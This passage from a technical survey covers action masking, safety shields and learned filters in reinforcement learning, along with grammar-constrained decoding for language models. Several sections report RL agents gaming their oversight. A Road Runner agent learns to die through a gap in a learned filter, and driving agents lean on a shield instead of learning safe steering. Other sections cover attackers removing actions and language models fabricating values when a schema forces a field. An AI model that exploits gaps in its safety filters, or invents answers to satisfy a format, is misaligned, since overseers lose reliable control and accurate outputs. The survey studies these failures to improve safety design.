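In the experiment, the probability of "descend" on a ladder fell below 0.0001 within 50 million steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, which removes the learning signal from the scores of forbidden actions, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices, is a common remedy for lost variety, but it provides no direct update in states the agent hasn't visited. It counteracts the decline only once the agent has visited the state and the probability is already small.

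In Craftax, suppression mostly delayed the unmasked agent. After a billion steps, it reached a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agent. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead, at 19.2 compared with 18.9. A shorter training run could have ended before the unmasked agent recovered.

### A classifier that replaces the rules

An agent trained with a mask avoids suppression but still needs the mask when it is used after training. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore added 43 outputs to the agent's network, each estimating the probability that one action is valid. During training, the game's rules supply both the mask and the correct answers for these outputs. Afterwards, the program permits every action whose estimate is above 0.5.

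Most entries in the mask are zeros, and most of those zeros are easy to predict, so entries the classifier already gets right dominate an ordinary training loss. The team first tried the focal loss, which multiplies each entry's usual loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. An entry with p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, and one with p = 0.5 contributes a quarter.

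Their preferred version, the KL-balanced loss, also weights each entry by its effect on the policy:

w = π(a|s) · | log π_correct(a|s) − log π_predicted(a|s) |

The last two terms are the action's probabilities under the correct mask and the predicted one. The program scales the weights in each state so that they add up to 1. If the policy would choose one action 90% of the time and another 1%, the first factor is 90 times as large for the more likely action, so the classifier's penalty for wrongly blocking that action is much larger.

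This weighting suits a game mask better than a safety mask. A false allow on an action that the policy picks once in 10,000 choices barely changes the policy, so it gets little weight even if the action would destroy the robot.

The table shows the results in Craftax for the strongest of the three network designs, averaged over four training runs.

| Training | Return with the correct mask | Return with the "predicted" mask |
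|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifier, focal loss | 45.0 | 21.2 |
| Mask and classifier, KL-balanced loss | 48.8 | 43.2 |

"Predicted" means different things in different rows. The agent trained without a mask uses none in either column. The mask-only agent has no trained classifier, so it has no meaningful prediction, and the paper also describes its test as removing the mask. The −0.9 therefore measures how the policy performs without a correct mask, not how much harm a trained classifier's mistakes cause.

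That agent achieved next to nothing. Craftax deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that loses nine points and achieves nothing scores −0.9. A likely reason is that the policy gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 even where the action was invalid, and an agent that keeps choosing it there just stands still. (In µRTS, agents kept part of their return after losing the mask.)

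In the last row, the classifier's errors reduce the return from 48.8 to 43.2, or by 11%. That is no better than the return of the agent trained without a mask, and roughly the same was true for the other two network designs. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the policy suffers because it trained with correct masks and then has to act with slightly different ones. If the correct mask won't be available after training, the learned one still gives people a list of predictions they can inspect and correct, though not a higher return. Training the classifier also seems worthwhile when the correct mask will remain available, since it raised the return from 45.6 to 48.8.

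### Why 99% accuracy can mislead

The classifier in Craftax reached an accuracy of about 99%. That figure counts single entries in the mask, and each decision depends on 43 of them. If errors are independent, the probability that all 43 are right is

0.99^43 = 0.65

so 35% of decisions have at least one wrong entry. For 99% of decisions to have a completely correct mask, the accuracy per entry would have to be 99.98%. Real errors tend to cluster in unusual states, which means fewer decisions with errors but more errors in each. The average is 0.43 wrong entries per decision either way.

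Small differences in accuracy can matter too. The team varied the weight on the classifier's loss during training. At the lowest weight, accuracy was about 97%, and the predicted mask reduced return noticeably more than at the higher weights, where accuracy was above 98%.

Accuracy also depends on how common each answer is. With 6 valid actions out of 43, a classifier that blocks everything is right 86% of the time. High accuracy can hide much worse failures on rare actions. Suppose "descend" is valid in one state in 1,000, and a classifier never permits it but gets every other entry right. Its overall accuracy is 99.998%, yet the agent can never leave the first floor. The predictor for vehicle routing had a similar weakness when forbidden stops far outnumbered permitted ones.

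A designer should therefore measure the false-block rate and the false-allow rate separately for each action. To measure the false-block rate for "descend", the test data must include enough states on a ladder, and a random sample of 10,000 states would contain only about ten.

### A box-stacking robot with a 98% mask

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Task Planners for Robotic Palletization*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to stack boxes on a pallet divided into 25 × 25 positions. With five waiting boxes and six ways to turn each, the agent has 18,750 actions. The team used a physics simulator to test which placements were stable, then trained a network to predict stability at all 625 positions at once.

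They scored the masks by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of positions marked stable in both the mask and the simulator, divided by the number marked stable in at least one. IoU is harder to inflate than accuracy because it ignores positions the mask correctly blocks. Suppose 50 positions are stable and the mask permits 45 of them plus 5 unstable ones. Its accuracy is 98.4%, but its IoU is 45/55, or 82%.

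The learned mask had an IoU of 89.2%, against 76.6% for a hand-written rule about how much of a box's base needs support. The agent filled 76.2% of the available space with the learned mask, against 72.7% with the rule and 38.1% without a mask. But the learned mask was less reliable for stacks unlike those in its training data, and a better policy builds new kinds of stacks, so Wu and colleagues retrained the mask on the states that each new policy produced. The first two rounds of retraining improved the results by 1.0% and 0.3%, and further rounds made no difference.

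Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference*, added soft boxes that collapse under heavy ones. The hand-written rule, which had previously only blocked some stable placements, now also permitted unstable ones, because a soft box can support the whole base of a heavy box and still give way. They trained a new learned mask alongside the policy, and it reached an IoU of about 98%.

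| How episodes ended | Hand-written rule | Learned mask | Learned mask, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack became unstable | 95% | 1% | 5% |
| The mask permitted no placement | 5% | 34% | 95% |
| All 40 boxes placed | 0% | 65% | 0% |

The learned mask almost eliminated collapses, but a third of the episodes ended because it permitted nowhere to put the chosen box. Some of these endings may be false blocks, and in others the pallet may really have had no stable position left. Careless stacking seems to be a large part of the explanation, since random placement with a mask learned in the same way got stuck 95% of the time (last column). The program also ended the episode without checking whether another waiting box would fit.

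In each state where the mask permits nothing, the simulator could test every position, and any stable one is a false block. These states would also make good training data. Zhang and colleagues kept all the data from episodes that ended in a collapse but only a random 10% of the rest, which favored states with a damaging false allow over states with a damaging false block.

### Learning the mask by trying actions

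Without a simulator to check actions, the agent may have to find out which ones are valid by trying them. Reboul and colleagues calculated how much reward the agent can lose this way in the worst case. Their agent plays T episodes of H steps each and can earn at most 1 per step. An invalid action ends the episode. Each state-action pair has d known features and is valid if a weighted sum of them is positive. The agent doesn't know the weights, but each attempt reveals the exact value of the sum. This is like learning by how much a beam exceeds its permitted load, not just that it fails.

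Regret is the total return the agent loses compared with one that knows the mask. The theorem states that for some environment, whatever learning method the agent uses, there is a mask for which

expected regret ≥ (H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

The environment in the proof has d − 1 doors (at least two), and only one is valid. Trying a wrong door wastes a whole episode and gives no hint about which of the remaining doors is right. With 43 doors and episodes of 10 steps, an agent that tries the doors in random order will, on average, pick 21 wrong ones and lose 210. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least 107.5, given enough episodes.

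An agent that assumes the best about every action it has not ruled out loses at most H · min(T, d), which is 440 in the example. This upper limit depends on the number of features, not the number of actions, so a design tool with a million possible changes and 20 features would make at most 20 invalid attempts. That holds only if the mask follows the weighted sum exactly and the feedback contains no noise.

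The agent can sometimes run its experiments when a failure would lose less reward. Suppose it can collect reward for nine steps and then, on the tenth, test an action with the same features as one of the doors. If the action fails, the agent loses about one step's reward instead of ten. Reboul and colleagues propose a second algorithm that searches for such opportunities, and in their simulations it usually lost less than the purely optimistic one.

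All of this assumes that a failure ruins at most one episode, which is reasonable for a game or a design program. In the example, a drone that learned its mask this way would crash 21 times on average, and each crash would enter the formula as a loss of ten points.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it gets only one try, so no learning method can guarantee a good result without extra information.

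Their solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, such as a human driver, what to do in unfamiliar states and reuse the answers in similar ones. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while the rate of questions falls to zero, even if some errors are irreversible. But progress can be very slow. If states have n dimensions, the bound on total regret grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is now the number of steps. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret takes about four million times as many steps. The mentor also shows only one good action per question, so the answers don't reveal which other actions a mask could permit.

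### Eliminating actions only when the evidence is strong

An early method for learning a mask gave actions the benefit of the doubt. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play Zork, a text adventure that answers impossible commands with messages such as "you cannot take that". The program turned these messages into a signal of 1 for a rejected command and 0 otherwise, and learned to predict the signal from the state. It eliminated a command only if

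estimate − margin > ℓ

where ℓ is the cut-off and the margin shrinks as the agent tries the command in similar states. The margin is √(β · xᵀV⁻¹x), where x is the list of features of the current state, V accumulates the features of the states where the agent has tried the command, and β sets the level of caution.

Suppose all states look alike and the game always rejects a certain command. With β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6, the values used for Zork, and a standard starting value of 1 for V, the program eliminates the command after seven attempts.

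If valid commands have an expected signal of at most ℓ, the rule never eliminates a valid command, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses. If invalid commands have an expected signal of at least u, the agent tries each at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times. Both results assume that the expected signal is a weighted sum of the features, which is only approximately true for features from a neural network. With 1,227 possible commands, the agent scored 16 of Zork's 350 points. The best earlier result with a comparable list of commands was 8.8.

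The rule permits any action about which the evidence is uncertain, whereas the robust shields described earlier block such actions. To make the rule similarly cautious, the designer would add the margin instead of subtracting it. The agent would then need another source of evidence about untried actions.

### Setting the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that an action is valid, C_allow the cost of taking an invalid action, and C_block the cost of being denied a valid one. Permitting the action has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_allow, and blocking it has an expected cost of p · C_block. The mask should therefore permit the action if

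p > C_allow / (C_allow + C_block)

| Cost of a false allow | Cost of a false block | Permit if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 0.9999 |

The cut-off of 0.5 in Craftax treats the two errors as equally bad. Zahavy and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.6 for invalidity, which, ignoring the margin, permits an action if p is at least 0.4. This is right if a false block is 1.5 times as bad as a false allow.

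A single cut-off for all actions is often a poor choice. In Craftax, an invalid "descend" wastes one turn, but wrongly blocking a valid one can keep the agent from the rest of the game, so its cut-off should be close to the one in the first row. For a drone, the cut-off for flying through a narrow gap should be higher if there is an easy way around it, because a false block then does little harm.

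The formula is also valid only if p is a real probability, which a classifier's output may not be. If an action is valid in 90% of the states that look the same to the classifier, the focal loss used in Craftax is lowest when the output is about 0.69. A cut-off of 0.5 would still permit the action, but a cut-off of 0.8 would wrongly block it. The designer should compare outputs with the actual share of valid actions in fresh data before choosing a cut-off.

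High cut-offs need a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that at most one permitted action in 10,000 is invalid, a designer needs to check about 30,000 independent test cases in which the mask permitted an action, and find no invalid actions among them. If fewer cases are available, actions that could cause serious harm need a separate filter that doesn't depend on the classifier.

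## How an error in the mask spreads and is exploited

The cut-off formula for a learned mask counts the loss from each error once, in the state where the error occurs. If an agent learns with the mask in place, the same error can cause a much larger loss. The agent may avoid a whole route because of one false block, and it may choose a falsely allowed action at every opportunity if that action has a high reward.

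### A false block three steps away

Suppose a safe action is worth 10, but the mask wrongly forbids it, and the best action it permits in that state is worth 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step and no rewards along the way, the error carries back to earlier states:

| Steps before the blocked action | Value of the route with a correct mask | Value with the wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
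| 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 0.73 |

Three steps before the blocked action, the agent also has an alternative worth 3. It should follow the route, which is worth 7.29, but the error makes the route seem worth only 0.73, so the agent takes the alternative. The mask is correct in this state, and the agent has made the best choice the mask allows. The error also lowers the value of the state before this one from 6.56 to 2.7. With a correct mask, the route would beat an alternative worth 3 from up to 11 steps away, so one wrong entry can change the agent's choice in any of those states.

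As in the job-shop example, the training curve doesn't show the error. The agent never takes the blocked action, so a reward of 10 never enters the data. More exploration doesn't help, because the mask limits random choices too. Once the agent learns to choose the alternative, it rarely visits the state with the wrong entry, so even a complete log of masks would contain few examples of the error.

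A shield that relies on a learned model can also prevent the trials that would improve the model, as the robust shields did. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) therefore introduces such a shield gradually.

Training a second agent with a different mask can reveal a loss in performance that neither agent's results would show alone. In their Snake experiments, Könighofer and colleagues also trained a cautious agent that earned most of its reward by eating apples. It did slightly worse with a shield that blocked any risk above 1% than with one that blocked only risks above 50%. The strict shield kept it away from apples when there was even a small risk of collision, which gave the other snake time to finish first.

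Some designers accept false blocks on purpose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the mask for crossing an intersection blocks some actions known to be safe, to leave a margin for uncertain predictions. According to the paper, the resulting policies may not be the best possible, and the size of the loss needs further study.

### A false allow that pays

Now suppose the mask permits ten actions in every state. One of them pays best but causes harm 1% of the time, and the reward does not record the harm. An agent that chooses at random picks this action on one step in ten, while a fully trained agent picks it every time. The probability of harm within 100 steps is

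random choice: 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

trained policy: 1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

An agent halfway through training that picks the action half the time has a 39% chance of causing harm. (Repeated use of a risk that a shield tolerates adds up in the same way, but here nobody has accepted the risk, because the mask treats the action as safe.)

A test with the wrong policy can therefore miss the problem. Even if the testers have a separate way to detect harm, ten runs of 100 steps have a 37% chance of causing no harm when actions are chosen at random, compared with 0.004% under the trained policy. The difference grows with the number of actions. If the mask permits 1,000 actions and only one is harmful, the random agent's risk per run falls to 0.1%, while the trained agent's stays at 63%.

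Tests under a random or early policy understate the risk when the harmful action earns a higher reward, as when a dangerous shortcut saves time. If the harmful action earned the lowest reward, the trained agent would almost never choose it, and a random test would overstate the risk.

### Waiting for the coyote

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) documents an agent that found such a gap. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed. The researchers treated losing a life on the first level as a forbidden outcome. But the agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second.

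A person watched the agent play for 4.5 hours and blocked actions that were about to lose it a life. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and replaced the person as the filter. The agent received a penalty whenever the filter blocked one of its actions.

The agent rarely died early in training, but after 16 million frames its death rate had risen almost to that of an agent with no filter. It had learned to die using only permitted actions, by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others in the game, which is probably why the filter failed to detect the danger.

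The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the filter's 20,000 training frames and then retrained it. Without a filter, the agent died about once every 200 frames. It died on average once every 500 frames with the first filter and once every 10,000 with the corrected one. The death rate with the first filter rose after the agent found the gap, so the average understates how often it died from then on.

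The relation between harm and reward was a useful warning sign. The death rate had spiked a few times before the discovery, but reward fell during those spikes, so the agent was not benefiting from the filter's mistakes. If harm and reward rise together, the policy has probably learned to exploit a gap in the filter.

The same method did not fail this way in Pong, where the forbidden result was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The filter blocked every attempt by several other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden area. A learned filter can evidently stop an agent trained to reach a forbidden result if that result is easy to recognise.

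### Leaving the driving to the shield

An agent can also exploit the shield's corrections. When a post-shield replaces an action, the designer must choose what reward to give the agent's original proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the proposal or giving it the reward earned by the replacement. They note that if the proposal gets the replacement's reward, unsafe proposals can easily become part of the best policy, because the shield always turns them into safe actions.

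One of their experiments used a simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block. It moved 3 pixels per step in an area 480 pixels wide and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees at a time. The shield monitored whether a wall was within 60 pixels. When corrections carried no penalty, the shielded car learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. However, neither the rewards nor the crash count measures how much of the safe steering came from the policy rather than the shield.

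*Safety through Permissibility* (2024) describes risky driving in a lane-keeping task, where the shield corrected the agent by reversing its steering command. The paper attributes the risky driving to the agent relying on the shield "as a crutch" and not learning the consequences of its actions.

### Charging for interventions

The obvious remedy is to penalize each intervention, as in the Snake and docking experiments. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) applies such a penalty throughout training, and there is evidence that these penalties can work. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties helped a simulated running robot learn to be safe sooner and made it safer in deployment, but they also lowered its return. When simple heuristics decided when to intervene, the penalty had to be relatively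 large for the robot to learn to be safe at all.

Other results are mixed. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The only version that found the best path had no penalty and gave the shield a ranked list of three actions, from which the shield took the first safe one. Every version with a penalty settled on a worse path, but so did a version without one that proposed a single action at a time, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation.

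A penalty for choosing blocked actions teaches an agent only about those actions. For the cautious snake, the penalty clearly reduced collisions in tests without a shield when the training shield had blocked actions with a risk above 1%, but it made little difference when the shield had blocked only those with a risk above 50%.

The agent may also forget what it learns. After mastering Pong with the filter in place, Saunders and colleagues' agent still attempted forbidden moves about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both learning and the random choice of moves. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the moves were, because it rarely tried them once it had learned to avoid them.

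The more basic problem is that a charge doesn't apply to harm the filter misses. Suppose a car can handle a stretch of road in three ways, and the designer introduces a charge of 3 per intervention:

| Behaviour | Reward | Interventions | Reward after the charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast and let the shield brake | 10 | 1 | 7 | safe |
| Drive fast through a gap in the shield | 9 | 0 | 9 | harm 1% of the time |
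| Brake in time | 8 | 0 | 8 | safe |

Without the penalty, the agent relies on the shield to brake, and no harm occurs. With the penalty, it switches to the gap, so the remedy makes the system less safe. The Road Runner agent had a similar incentive, since it was penalized for the deaths the filter prevented but not for those the filter missed. A penalty also makes false blocks more harmful. If the shield wrongly steps in once on a safe route worth 10, the agent will prefer a route worth 8.

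In a simulator, the designer can detect harm independently of the filter and penalize it as well. The gap in the example yields 1 more in reward than braking but causes harm 1% of the time, so braking is the better choice only if the penalty for harm exceeds 100.

### Legal moves that reveal hidden pieces

A correct mask can still cause trouble by giving away information. In Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see the opponent's pieces, a player who tries an illegal move may choose again, and *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2021) explains that the player then knows more about the board. *MAPLE* (2026) describes similar rules in Dark Hex, where a referee tells players only whether an attempted move is legal, and in Phantom Go, where the referee adds a few details.

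In these games, players learn where hidden stones are one attempted move at a time, but a mask computed from the true board reveals them all at once. On a 121-cell Dark Hex board with ten hidden opponent stones, the mask forbids the cells with the agent's own stones, which the agent can see, and ten others, which must hold the opponent's stones. In Phantom Go, the mask reveals the stones slightly less exactly, because other rules also make some empty points illegal. *MAPLE* avoids this leak in Phantom Go by giving its network a record of the moves the referee has already rejected, which a human player would also have.

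Some games with hidden pieces don't have this problem. In dark chess, players see every square their pieces can move to, so they always know their exact legal moves, as *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) points out. In *InfoChess* (2026), each piece reveals the squares around it, which is enough to determine where it can move. In general, a mask reveals nothing new if it satisfies this condition:

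if o(s) = o(s′), then m(s,a) = m(s′,a) for every action a

Here o(s) is everything the player has observed by the time the game reaches state s. If two states look the same to the player but have different masks, the player can tell from the mask which state the game is in.

An agent can exploit hidden information in the mask even if the mask isn't part of the network's input. Suppose a policy always scores "attack" above "move", and the mask permits an attack only if an enemy is in range. The agent will then attack exactly when an enemy is in range, even if it can't see the enemy.

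Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) encountered this in *SMACv2*, a StarCraft benchmark for teams of agents. To require agents to share information, they made each enemy reliably visible only to the first agent that spotted it. This made little difference to the results with the usual mask. They think the mask encouraged agents to favour attacks, because an attack would go ahead only if it was possible. They removed the mask for this task and let invalid actions do nothing. Teams of six agents then came close to solving several versions of the task when every agent could see the enemies, but struggled when only the first agent to spot an enemy could reliably see it.

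The same thing can happen when an agent trains in a driving simulator. If the simulator gives the shield the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the agent can learn to keep going until the shield blocks it. On a real road, the shield's sensors may not detect the pedestrian either.

### Blocking useful actions on purpose

An outsider who can influence a mask can cause false blocks. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied this mainly in versions of Leduc poker, a simplified game with two betting rounds. An attacking program learned which legal actions to remove from one player, usually one at a time and never all of them. The table shows that player's average result per hand.

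| Decision points in the game | Nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

In the largest game, the player lost 4.8 times as much with learned removal as with random removal. The attacker's advantage came mostly from choosing where to remove actions. When both methods removed actions at the same number of decision points in the smallest game, the result was −2.32 with learned removal and −1.03 with random removal. An attacker that saw only public information, and not the player's cards, still brought the result down to −1.71.

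In a grid game where the agent had to reach a goal before a pursuer caught it, always removing "up" had no measurable effect, because the agent took another route. Learning which action to remove in each position lowered the average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

Kujur estimates the damage from forcing one action as

loss ≈ (probability of reaching the state) × (value of the best action − value of the forced action)

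The formula assumes that the agent behaves the same everywhere else. In the earlier example of a false block, without discounting, the formula predicts a loss of 10 − 1 = 9. The true loss is 7, because the agent switches to the alternative worth 3. Kujur's theorem gives the product as a minimum loss, which can't be right for an agent that can reroute. But in a game, an opponent who learns to exploit the forced moves can push the loss above the product.

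That may explain why further training did not help. A normally trained player averaged −0.58 when the attack began only at test time, but −2.65 after both sides kept learning with the attack in place. Removing random actions during training seemed to help a little, improving the result from −2.45 to −1.82, though the margins of error overlap. Kujur suggests instead giving the player spare options at the most important decision points.

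These games had at most five actions per decision, and the attacker changed the mask directly. An attacker who can alter only the sensor readings has less control, because the system applies only masks that correspond to states it can recognise. False readings may still be enough for an attack. If they make the state map show an obstacle, the mask blocks the way forward, as could also happen with a faulty sensor. If they leave no permitted action, they trigger the fallback.

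A cautious filter may be easier to attack in this way. A shield that permits only actions that are safe in every possible state will block a useful action as soon as one dangerous state becomes possible, so the attacker only has to make the system unsure whether the state is dangerous. A more permissive filter would resist this attack better, but false readings that hide a real danger could more easily cause a false allow.

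## Hard filters on the output and tool calls of language models

Programs that use a language model often need its answer in a fixed format, such as JSON, which consists of named fields and values. A schema specifies which fields the answer must have and which values each may take. Software can enforce the schema with an action mask. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the actions are all the possible next tokens.

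### One step of token masking

Suppose a schema requires the priority of a support ticket to be "low" or "high", and the model has written everything up to the start of that value. A program called an incremental parser compares the text with the grammar, the formal rules for valid output, and returns the tokens that may follow. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, the system then prunes all the others, and the remaining tokens share out the lost probability, as under any action mask:

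| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.50 | 0 |
| high | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| low | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

The model picks one of the two remaining tokens, and the parser computes a new mask for the next step. A correct parser permits a token only if some valid text can follow it, so this mask has closure, and the output is always valid unless a length limit cuts it short.

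### Correct entries, wrong proportions

Closure guarantees that a valid continuation exists, but the model may be very unlikely to write it. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Left alone, it continues validly after A only 1% of the time, and after B 90% of the time. The probabilities of the two kinds of valid output are

A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

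Among valid outputs, A should therefore appear 0.009/0.099 = 9% of the time. With token masking it appears 90% of the time, because the mask permits both starts and leaves their probabilities unchanged. After A, the mask forces the model into a continuation it would hardly ever have chosen. Neither start is a false allow, since each can lead to valid output. The distortion arises because the mask can only permit or forbid A, when A's probability should be lowered but not set to zero.

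Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked the model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that begin with 1. Under this mask, 30% of the outputs ended in 1. Whenever the model began with 0, the grammar allowed only 00000.

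Grammar-aligned decoding is their name for producing valid outputs in the right proportions. It requires this correction at every step:

corrected probability of token t ∝ P(t | text so far) · c(text so far, t)

Here c is the probability that the model, without a mask, would finish a valid output. In the first example, c is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Ordinary masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1. The exact value of c is impractical to compute because it depends on every way the model might continue.

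A simple way to get the right proportions is to let the model write without a mask and discard invalid outputs. About one output in ten would pass in the example with A and B, but almost none might pass under a strict grammar. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes along each path. It uses these records to lower its estimates of c, so the proportions approach the right ones over many samples.

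Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Parser Already Knows* that ASAp ran up to 20 times slower than masking. Their method, SHIM, trains a small model on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar to estimate c from the parser's state and the candidate token. SHIM's full versions came four to five times closer to the right proportions than masking did, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and took at most 1.25 times as long. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask permits, so the output stays valid.

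These methods reproduce the model's own preferences among valid outputs, which helps only if those preferences are good. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn which beginnings lead to bad outputs.

### What format constraints do to accuracy

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured separately how much performance models lose when asked for a format and how much they lose when a mask enforces it. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, in four formats. On the reasoning tasks, asking for a format lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models (models anyone can download) by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with a mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. If that holds generally, better sampling can recover only a small part of the loss.

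Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when a mask enforced XML on one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholder text.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite pattern on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

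| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced by a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

The request did little harm here and sometimes helped, but the mask lowered Llama's score by 25 points. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, with different results. On the competition mathematics used by Lee and colleagues, its score fell by 9.1 points when it was asked for JSON and by 15.6 points when the mask was also applied. The loss evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so neither study's average reliably predicts the loss in a new application.

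Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, suggests that format matters most when a problem is near the limit of what the model can do. On easy problems, asking for JSON changed accuracy by at most four points. On hard ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. Much of Haiku's loss came from a length limit that cut off its longer JSON answers. GPT-4o-mini's loss persisted when the length limit was quadrupled, so the cutoff can't explain it.

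The largest drop came when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call. Accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because the model wrote the call's arguments without first working through the problem. A constraint like this blocks the tokens the model needs to find the answer. Letting the model reason in free text and imposing the format afterwards recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues also had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average over a single pass but used roughly twice as many tokens.

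A mask can also improve results. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints matching the task's programming language help small models more than large ones. The match matters because a grammar that leaves out part of the language blocks correct programs.

### A form with no place for "unknown"

A schema can also block the only true answer. If a field must be "positive", "negative" or "mixed" and the document contains no evidence, the correct answer is "unknown", and leaving it off the list is a false block. When a routing mask blocked the last remaining customer, no options were left, which triggered the fallback. Here the wrong answers remain available, so the model picks one and the program receives valid JSON.

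*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions of this kind. One input was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. The models had to describe the public's reaction in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each of several models invented a reaction.

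| Model | Prose | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly, since the input and the question never changed. Telling it not to infer sentiment made no difference when the field was required. Haiku's zero in the last column has a different cause. The prompt asked for the schema but no mask enforced it, so Haiku was free to answer in prose, and in all 40 trials it explained why it could not fill in the form.

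Whether a model invents a value also depends on the type of field. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 a support ticket for a call that nobody had transcribed, it invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the mood field had a fixed list of values. It never invented a quotation from the customer. The quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write that no quote was available.

Adding an "insufficient evidence" option solves the problem only for models that use it. Usman also enforced the schema with a mask on five open-weight models and permitted this option, but all five still invented a reaction in every trial. Two of them used the option, but only to rate how controversial the post was, after they had already made up the public's mood.

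A mask can also make a model worse at declining to call a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests that one of ten listed tools could handle and 200 that none could, in English and Korean. The mask permitted the ten tool names and "None". Compared with free answers, it made the models worse at declining in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, and no better in the other two.

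The same mask made the models better at choosing a tool when one was needed. For the smallest model in English, with answers limited to one line in both cases, the mask raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but lowered correct refusals from 59.0% to 35.5%. A test with only requests that needed a tool would have shown only the improvement. Lee also found that the harm to individual answers rose steeply once the mask removed more than about half of the model's probability for the first token. A system that logs this share can flag such answers for review.

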